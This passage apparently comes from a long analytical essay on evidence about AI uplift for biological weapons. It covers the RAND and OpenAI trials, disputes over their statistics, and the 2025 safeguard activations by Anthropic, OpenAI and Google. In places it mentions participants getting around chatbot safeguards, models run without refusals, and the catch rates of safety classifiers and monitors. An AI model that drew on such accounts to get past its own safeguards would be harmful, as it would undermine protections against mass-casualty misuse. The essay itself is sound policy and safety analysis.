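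Twelve teams are too few for firm conclusions. The internet-only team in scenario 4 used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of the exercise, and RAND suspected that it had underperformed. If scenario 4 is excluded, the chatbot teams trail by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 1.0 points, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would require a sample ten times as large. The first figure is a little optimistic. Judging by the published scores, 1.0 is roughly the smallest gap that would have counted as significant, so if chatbots raised scores by one point, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. The scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. It is therefore very unlikely that the chatbots of 2023 could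 turn a typical bad plan into a good one, but they may have improved plans modestly.

RAND also ran three extra teams on scenario 3. Two of them had operational experience and a chatbot but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest marks of all 15 teams. These two teams were the closest to novices in the trial, but RAND had no similar team with only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots helped them. This is a serious gap, because the warnings of 2023 were mostly about people without expertise.

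RAND added the third team partway through, after noticing that the others were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest mark in the study. After checking the chat logs and speaking to the team, RAND traced the good biology score to careful reading of published papers and found that the team had not relied on the chatbot for its main tactics either. The team started late, and only four judges marked its plan, without the two-day discussion that had lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average. With the same deduction, it would have come second. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a chatbot.

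The teams' impressions of the chatbots were a poor guide to the quality of their plans. Chatbot A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. Chatbot B answered more readily, and the team that used it in scenario 1 said it was getting the information it needed, but that team wrote the worst plan of the 12. This is a reason to put less trust in the MIT studies of 2023, which relied heavily on what participants reported about the chatbots.

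RAND offered three possible explanations for its null result. The participants may not have known enough to imitate real attackers, the design of the study may have prevented realistic plans, or planning a biological attack may be very hard. RAND admitted that the first two could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous. It had not tested any model without safeguards or measured how far the models fell short. It wrote that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Elsewhere in the report, though, RAND stated flatly that planning such an attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023, which fits the data less well.

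### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 people worked alone. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people chosen at random had the internet and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the other 25 had only the internet.

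OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and each participant completed one written task for each stage. Every task concerned a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three. A Gryphon specialist marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the marks.

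On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Participants who used GPT-4 were no faster or more inventive, and they did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI pointed out that the gain in completeness may be partly an illusion, because language models write long answers while people who search the web don't always write down everything they find.

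The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent much of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their knowledge, the missing safeguards, or both, so it does not establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners. The students also had a median age of 25 and more experience than OpenAI had expected, so they were not typical beginners.

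RAND's inexperienced teams used chatbots with safeguards and had no comparison group, and OpenAI gave its unrestricted model only to people with doctorates. Neither trial therefore tested novices with a model that would answer anything, which was the combination that worried people about open-weight models.

Walsh also found a problem with how OpenAI scored the answers. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so a person who made one mistake at the start could score about the same as a person who knew nothing. OpenAI chose this method because failure at a basic step would prevent success later on. But the trial was meant to measure how much a chatbot helps, and this scoring method leaves out some of that help.

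OpenAI's trial gave weak evidence that GPT-4 can help people find information about biological threats. OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" that was too small to be conclusive, and wrote in its discussion that the unrestricted version of GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find such information.

### The dispute over a footnote

None of the differences OpenAI found was statistically significant, but this depended on its decision to correct for multiple tests, which it explained in a footnote and an appendix. A single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on each measure, for each task, among both experts and students.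 If it corrected for all 50 combinations, a difference had to meet a threshold of 0.1% instead of 5%.

The footnote adds that if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed a correction, the difference would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a scientist tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one gives a significant result. OpenAI was asking one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought the company had made an honest mistake that led it to underreport the risk.

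Marcus is largely right about the correction. OpenAI had called its trial a tripwire, and correcting for dozens of comparisons makes it less likely to trigger a warning. The company partly conceded this when it wrote that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could be far worse. The correction can be defended because OpenAI had five measures and did not name total accuracy as the main one in advance, and people who can choose their main measure after seeing the data will find significant results too often. Marcus's proposed follow-up, with more experts and a single test registered beforehand, would deal with this problem.

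His other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that in all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the GPT-4 group could have led on every task just because its experts happened to be slightly better. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, chance would put four or more of those five people in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

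Statistical significance would not have settled how much the result matters either. OpenAI called the gains it measured mild, but Marcus called 0.88 points "a lot". OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Marcus replied that even a tiny effect could be disastrous if it helped one malicious expert succeed. He could be right, but the trial provides no way to convert its scores into a probability of that happening.

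### From a plan to a weapon

RAND's most careful statement in its report was that, within the limits of the method, the researchers had not identified any substantial advantage from a language model. In the abstract, RAND wrote that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. According to Walsh, RAND said in the press release that such models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. Across these versions, the claim became stronger, and its subject changed from the quality of written plans to the risk of an attack.

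Walsh thought RAND's conclusion might be an overstatement for this reason. He made the same objection to OpenAI's phrase "biological threat creation accuracy", since the participants had looked up information and had created nothing. RAND's researchers knew the difference, and wrote that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. They borrowed the analogy from *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, in which Ng called fears of AI catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

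People usually use this distinction to argue that a good plan from a chatbot is less dangerous than it looks. But it also means that a null result on planning puts no upper limit on the risk of an attack. A chatbot that adds nothing to a plan might still help someone work out why an experiment had failed, and neither trial examined this.

### How far a null result should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbots of 2023 gave people real uplift on tasks like these. Suppose also that a trial would detect this uplift 30% of the time if it exists and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it does not. The 30%, like the 90% used below, is assumed for this example because neither RAND nor OpenAI published a figure for statistical power.

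The trial produces a null result 70% of the time if the uplift is real and 95% of the time if there is none. A null result therefore multiplies the odds of uplift by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Starting from even odds, this lowers the probability of uplift from 50% to about 42%. With 90% power, a null result would multiply the odds by 0.10/0.95, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 10%.

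The weaker trial would barely narrow the disagreement. A person who began at 80% would end at about 75%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 8%. RAND's trial falls between the two examples for an uplift of one full point on its scale, because it had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its null result should reduce a 50% belief in such an uplift to about 34%, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller effects.

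OpenAI's result is harder to interpret because it is null only after the correction. A significant finding from a trial with 30% power multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05, or six, which would raise a 50% belief to about 86%. No reasonable person should move from 42% to 86% because of the choice of correction. The formula allows this because it depends only on whether the result crossed the threshold, not on how close it came. A borderline result like this one should leave people near where they started, perhaps slightly more inclined to believe that the unrestricted model helped experts.

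These findings apply only to the models tested, so they give almost no reason to revise forecasts such as Dario Amodei's, which was about later models.

### How the results were reported and used

RAND seemed to have changed its position between October 2023 and January 2024. Its October newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), said that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed if attackers could use AI. The January edition, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), acknowledged that the models could produce troubling content but noted that this content often matched what was already online.

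In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (April 2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wrote that RAND's January report "essentially reverses the tone" of its interim report, and treated the change as a lesson in the risks of premature regulation. The tone had changed, but RAND had not reversed a finding, because the interim report had left open whether chatbots offered anything beyond the internet. The critics have a better complaint about timing, because RAND issued its warning two weeks before President Biden's executive order and published the January comparison almost three months after it.

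ITIF also wrote that experts "have concluded" that language models do not significantly enhance anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. This presents two small trials, one of which leaned the other way, as a settled consensus.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to RAND's work in a post on 2 November 2023, before the final results came out. He wrote that a chatbot might save an attacker a little time over a search engine, but asked, "do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?" (quoted in DailyAI, 2024). DailyAI wrote that the January report confirmed his assessment. The report did support him on chatbots and search engines, but his main point was about laboratory work, which RAND had not tested.

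Journalists interpreted OpenAI's trial differently. Bloomberg, as quoted by Marcus, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. In *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, Anders (2024) reported for Semafor Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI might be playing down concerns to calm policymakers who were putting pressure on it. The Verge noticed the footnote, according to the blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) treated the trial as a reason for caution after RAND's reassuring result.

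OpenAI published a footnote that undermined its own null result and called for urgent further work, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to reassure lawmakers.

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Ng founded, gave the figures correctly and reported that GPT-4 was "barely more helpful" than the web. But a few paragraphs later it treated the result as evidence that GPT-4 was "no more likely than web search" to help someone build a biological weapon, and as "a welcome antidote" to the anxiety that "AI alarmists" had created with scenarios such as human extinction, none of which the trial had tested.

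People who worried about AI also simplified the results. On the forum LessWrong, where many of them gather, a post about the second trial was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. An earlier post originally claimed in its title that RAND "doesn't believe" current models are helpful for developing biological weapons. A moderator thought this presumed too much about a large organisation and changed the title to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

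A commenter on that earlier post objected that RAND's teams had used chatbots with safeguards, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the safeguards away. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence that open release is safe. OpenAI's expert group is closer to the open-weight case because its model did not refuse, and that group had the larger gains. But neither trial tested an open-weight model without safeguards, and those available in 2023 might have been less capable than GPT-4.

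By August 2024, the two trials were being reported as a single expert opinion. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that experts from OpenAI and RAND, among others, said current language models didn't increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, partly because there was too little data to train them. Neither trial had offered that explanation. The same summer, opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, also complained that the evidence for catastrophic risk was thin.

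Axios also reported a disagreement at a public event in Washington. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the weapons scholar who had doubted the warnings in 2023, wanted a better understanding of what biological AI models can do before anyone regulated them. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that "we need to listen to the AI developers" about the next generation of models. This is reasonable advice because developers see new models first, but following it would mean relying on companies' forecasts just when the public trials had failed to confirm their concerns.

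### The strongest scholarly case for doubt

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024, was the most thorough sceptical review. It examined whether the published evidence supported the attention that governments were giving to the subject. Its 13 authors included Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who had helped make marginal risk central to the debate over open-weight models. Some of the others worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that release open-weight models. To be consistent, anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interests would also have to consider the interests of these companies.

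Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether chatbots help people gather information and plan an attack: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a brief report from Anthropic on its Claude 3 model. The classroom exercise had no internet-only group, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without giving full details of its methods. Gryphon had taken part in every study except the classroom exercise, so those three were less independent than they appeared. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. They noted that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had reached the same view in January 2024.

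The review overstates its evidence in places. According to its summary of the four studies, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND's chatbot teams did slightly worse than the others, and the review's own entry for Anthropic lists the statistical significance as unclear. It lists OpenAI's trial as showing no significant uplift but omits the footnote about total accuracy.

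Peppin and colleagues' stronger argument does not depend on these trials. Like the scholars of weapons programmes, they stressed that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs, and they knew of no experiment linking better information from a chatbot to success at any later stage. They also found that AI safety researchers and specialists in biological risk rarely cited each other, which supports the House Science Committee's complaint that AI safety research was too self-referential.

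To show how high the barriers are, they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of their sources was congressional testimony by Kevin Esvelt, who co-authored the MIT classroom exercise. The same number can also support a warning, because the briefers feared that AI would enlarge this group, and its current size does not show how quickly it could grow.

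The review also covers AI tools built specifically for biology, such as models that predict the structure of proteins. It describes these tools as still unreliable, short of data and hard to use without expertise, so the danger comes mainly from governments and other sophisticated users. It nevertheless urges policymakers to pay more attention to specialised models and less to general chatbots. It criticises rules based on computing power, like the separate threshold for biological models in Biden's order, because developers can build these models with relatively little computing power and can easily manipulate the definition of a biological model.

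They began their conclusion by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." This is a fair standard for the claim that chatbots had already put biological weapons within reach of ordinary people. It fits the forecast less well, because it is not very extraordinary to expect that systems rapidly improving at science will become more useful for harmful science too. It is harder to predict when this will happen and by how much, and the briefers had published little evidence on either question.

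Peppin and colleagues were more careful than many people who used the same trials. They wrote that their findings offered no conclusions about future models and that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". They thought biological harms from AI "remain a future risk rather than an immediate threat", a distinction similar to one Amodei had drawn in his Senate testimony. He and Peppin's group disagreed mainly about what governments should do before the evidence was available. Amodei wanted compulsory tests, while Peppin's group warned against mandating assessments that lacked scientific rigour.

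The two trials contained no information about later models, which was the obvious reply to anyone who cited them against the forecast. Christopher Mouton, who led RAND's study, made this point in January 2024, when he said that the failure of current models "doesn't preclude the possibility" that future ones would succeed. RAND did not know whether the task was slightly too hard for those models or would always be too hard for any model. A single trial of one generation of models cannot answer that, because it doesn't show how ability changes between generations.

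In their sceptical review, Peppin and colleagues quoted newer evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat, although the company still considered the risk limited because non-experts would lack the laboratory skills. RAND had found no such help from the models of summer 2023. At the end of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a warning by two other researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025).

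## The safeguards that AI developers switched on in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each concluded that one of their new models might be useful enough to an attacker to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic acted in May, OpenAI in July and Google in August. Each company had already published a policy with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it had promised to strengthen its safeguards. None of them announced that its model had definitely crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

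### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold for these protections as the point where a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic STEM background, such as an undergraduate degree, who want to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

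The wording varies between documents. In the system card for the Claude 4 models (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a release), Anthropic describes help to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. A model that helped greatly with one stage but failed at the rest would meet the version with "or" but not the one with "and". Neither version defines "significantly". Anthropic does measure success against a fixed baseline, what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, rather than comparing each model only with the one before.

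Anthropic switched on the safeguards without claiming that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said in its announcement that its policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

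Anthropic had also decided to use ASL-3 protections on its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it expected later models to come close to the threshold, and it wanted practice in running the protections. It might therefore have switched them on even if the tests of Opus 4 had gone better, so the decision is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, and the test results are better evidence.

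The test results for Opus 4 were mixed. Anthropic gave the model two long virology tasks on a computer, and treated a score below 50% as reassuring and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. The model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

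Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was more vivid in an interview with *TIME*, describing someone trying to make a dangerous virus and adding that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". His statement is consistent with the system card, but a reader could easily miss the word "might".

Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions, because it expected an attacker to need help throughout a long project. It accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions. The company also paid outsiders to report weaknesses, exempted vetted users with legitimate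 needs, and put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

### Anthropic's uplift trial

The most direct evidence about people came from a controlled trial that Anthropic described in the same system card. Participants, recruited through two outside companies, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Deloitte graded the plans.

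| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Every participant made what Anthropic called critical failures, presumably errors serious enough to ruin the plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them. The scores therefore show much better plans, but they do not show that any plan would have worked. A real attacker, though, could go back and fix mistakes, which participants had little chance to do in a two-day exercise.

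Anthropic had worked out that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule out the model having reached the ASL-3 threshold.

This is reasonable for such small groups, though it looks inconsistent. If the ± figures describe the spread among individuals, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the uplift from Opus 4 is about 1.7 to 3.7 times. The other usual readings make the range wider. The trial therefore could not reliably establish whether the uplift was above or below 2.8 times.

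The higher figure may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times a score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not state the maximum score, but if it was 100%, no model could have reached the alarm level in this trial, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative alarm level, a raw uplift of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could still produce a result that failed to reassure, and Anthropic used it in this way.

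Anthropic presented the result as an update to RAND's null result with 2023 models. Differences between the two trials could explain part of the change, since RAND's chatbots had safeguards and its teams had seven weeks. But Anthropic's own series suggests that the stronger models were the main cause. Under the updated marking scheme, Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced an uplift of 1.53 times, and the figure rose with each stronger model.

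Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people, some of whom had access to Claude, and saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for Claude to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than many people think. A trial of eight people doing easy tasks cannot establish much about uplift or tacit knowledge, and Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study.

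### OpenAI's warning and ChatGPT agent

Before OpenAI switched on its safeguards, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, and that its current models, such as o3, were still below that level. Axios reported the same forecast from OpenAI executives in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

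OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company had updated in April, defines a model as having High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. A higher level, Critical, applies to models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help.

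The June warning stated its weaknesses more openly than the 2023 testimony had. OpenAI admitted that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they could not definitively predict misuse. It argued that waiting for an attack before choosing the level of protection would be unacceptable.

On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and complete multi-step tasks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI had made the June forecast itself, and its own decision fulfilled it within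 a month.

OpenAI's earlier models had already been on the edge of High capability, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. The company reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model across the threshold without any single release looking alarming. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also means that no single test result explains the decision.

The test results were inconclusive. ChatGPT agent was better than earlier OpenAI models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but scored below the expert median of 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, all the models beat 80% of individual experts with PhDs, but none matched the experts' consensus answers. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard SecureBio questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. But it failed the hard virology questions from SecureBio that o3 had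 failed.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They rated it about 7.7 out of 10 on average for the tasks they tried. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that beginners would still need practical skill and judgment. It also gave wrong details that could delay even someone with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars.

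None of this measured biological uplift. OpenAI's threshold is defined relative to what novices could do with older tools, but the system card's tests included no group of novices using only those tools. The specialists were making informed guesses about who would benefit. OpenAI could not have used this evidence to show that the model was above the threshold or safely below it.

OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. The company trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on risky research. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second judged whether each answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It planned a less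 restricted version for vetted researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company later treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High capability too.

Outside reactions were divided. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for using outside testers. OpenAI's policy also requires security measures at this level, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the launch, argued that the standard for them is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Both can be right, because outsiders could examine OpenAI's decision to act but not the quality of its security.

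### Google's early warning

Google acted two weeks later, and more tentatively. Its policy uses Critical Capability Levels, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* defines as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk without measures to reduce it. Earlier in 2025, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of them.

On 1 August 2025, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for a version that spends longer reasoning about each problem. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Google's review found the model may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for the first level of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It explained this as having enough technical knowledge to significantly help actors with few resources.

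Google reported only a possible early warning, and even a definite one would be a weaker finding than reaching the level itself. Google still tightened its precautions that year, as Hindustan Times reported, because, like the other two companies, it could no longer rule out the danger.

By August, three competing companies had reached similar conclusions within about ten weeks of each other. Their agreement is some evidence that the concern was not limited to one company, but it is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the companies relied on some of the same tests and specialists. SecureBio, for example, had helped both Anthropic and OpenAI.

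### What the virology test could and could not show

One of the shared tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. People cannot simply look up the answers, and many questions include images. Experts averaged about 22%, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. Their average was so low partly because the version of the test used to measure it gives credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

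Anthropic reported that Claude went from below this baseline to well above it within a year. By May 2025, even the older Sonnet 3.7 had passed it. These results count strongly against anyone who thought language models could only repeat textbook biology.

Outscoring experts on virology questions is weak evidence that a model has crossed a weapons threshold. OpenAI used a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which people averaged 40%, and found that even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored higher. Yet in April 2025, OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. Either that judgment was wrong, or a model can beat the human average on such questions long before it can help a novice make a weapon.

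Ho and Berg thought a low score on these tests was reassuring but a high one was ambiguous. They rated the virology test as the most informative of the common benchmarks. In another benchmark, a model has to find mistakes that testers have inserted into published protocols, which is an odd task because an attacker could download the correct version. By Ho and Berg's count, question sets like these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's.

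Ho and Berg also considered two objections from sceptics that no developer's tests fully addressed. Sceptics argued that making a weapon takes physical skill, which written questions cannot measure, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg replied that virologists do not seem to treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than others, and that many people already have access to laboratories. The second reply is stronger, but people who work in laboratories often have training too, so it does not apply to the untrained novice described in the 2023 warnings.

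Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. This is the right way to read the 2025 evidence, because a company can later switch off safeguards that prove unnecessary, whereas an attack would be irreversible. Mistakenly restricting a whole industry would do much more harm than one company's unnecessary safeguards, so the same evidence supports a law less strongly.

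### Companies as judges of their own models

The public could not check most of these judgments. Anthropic kept some thresholds and results secret because they were sensitive, although it gave its complete assessment to the outside partners that tested its models. Ho and Berg accepted that secrecy has a purpose but noticed that companies also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial. They wrote that they could do little more than trust the companies about much of the evidence.

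Other developers disclosed far less. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently leaves out older work, since OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with a hundred people and Meta had run a trial with Llama 3. The company that published the most also gave its critics the most to criticise, since developers that tested nothing had no awkward results to explain.

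A company can also change the thresholds it sets for itself. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4. It changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and by May 2025 it had a general description of the ASL-4 thresholds but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic responded to criticism by saying that it had a formal process for changing the policy. No outside body could enforce either version of the promise.

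Critics also suspected that companies might profit from alarm, because calling a product dangerous can make it seem powerful. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, called it notable that OpenAI published its June warning one day after accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. She gave no evidence of a connection beyond the timing, which is weak support for one.

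Ho and Berg saw the opposite incentive, for companies to test or report too little, because a company that finds a dangerous capability has to add safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. They would trust outside bodies more, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, SecureBio and RAND.

A company that warns about the dangers of AI in general gives up almost nothing and may win attention or favourable rules. Declaring that its own product needs restrictions places a burden on the company, so the decisions of 2025 are more credible than the testimony of 2023. The burden was modest, though. Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect a narrow range of traffic and add a moderate amount of computing, and both companies released their models on schedule or close to it.

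### Brent and McKelvey's warning

The developers wrote that they could not rule out the danger. Brent and McKelvey went much further in the RAND paper published on 31 December 2025, almost two years after RAND's null result. They concluded that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons", and that safety tests that treated tacit knowledge as a barrier had created a false sense of security.

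The researchers began with a case study of a Norwegian ultranationalist who had built an explosive through complex chemistry. They drew on that case, and on past efforts to document how to produce viruses, to list the elements that make a technical project succeed and that a language model can put into words. They then held long conversations with three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

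This method cannot show the increase in risk claimed in the paper's title. Brent and McKelvey describe no comparison group with only the internet and no novices trying to follow the advice. People with expertise asked the questions and judged the answers, so the conversations are closer to Casagrande's demonstration than to RAND's trial. The case study is also weak because they chose someone who succeeded, and did so in chemistry. Making an explosive does not involve working with living material, which weapons scholars stress is difficult.

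The paper is more useful against the sceptical argument that no model can explain the practical steps because they are manual skills that experts cannot put into words. A single accurate explanation is a counterexample. It does not show that a novice could carry out the steps, but it does show that words can convey more of the skill than the argument assumes.

All three models were older than Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so if Brent and McKelvey are right, the safeguards of 2025 came too late. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so Meta cannot withdraw the copies that people have downloaded, and a classifier on another company's product would not restrict their use.

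The two RAND publications had different authors, models and methods, though journalists and officials could easily describe the later one as RAND changing its mind. The earlier one reported a controlled experiment, while the later one appeared in a RAND series of expert perspectives on policy. Readers who trust RAND have no reason to prefer the later conclusion just because it is newer.

### How Amodei's forecast turned out

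These events happened close to the period Dario Amodei had given in a warning to the Senate. He had said that by some point between July 2025 and July 2026, AI without suitable safeguards might fill in "all the missing pieces" of a biological attack.

Amodei was right that the uplift from AI models would grow. In 2023, Anthropic judged the uplift from its models to be small but growing quickly, and in its 2025 trial, Claude more than doubled the scores of people's plans. He was also nearly right about when companies would think they needed stronger safeguards, since the first company to switch them on did so two months before the period he had predicted. He deserves less credit for that than it seems, because he ran that company.

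Specialists outside the companies had expected slower progress. For a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. Most of the experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Testing with SecureBio indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025.

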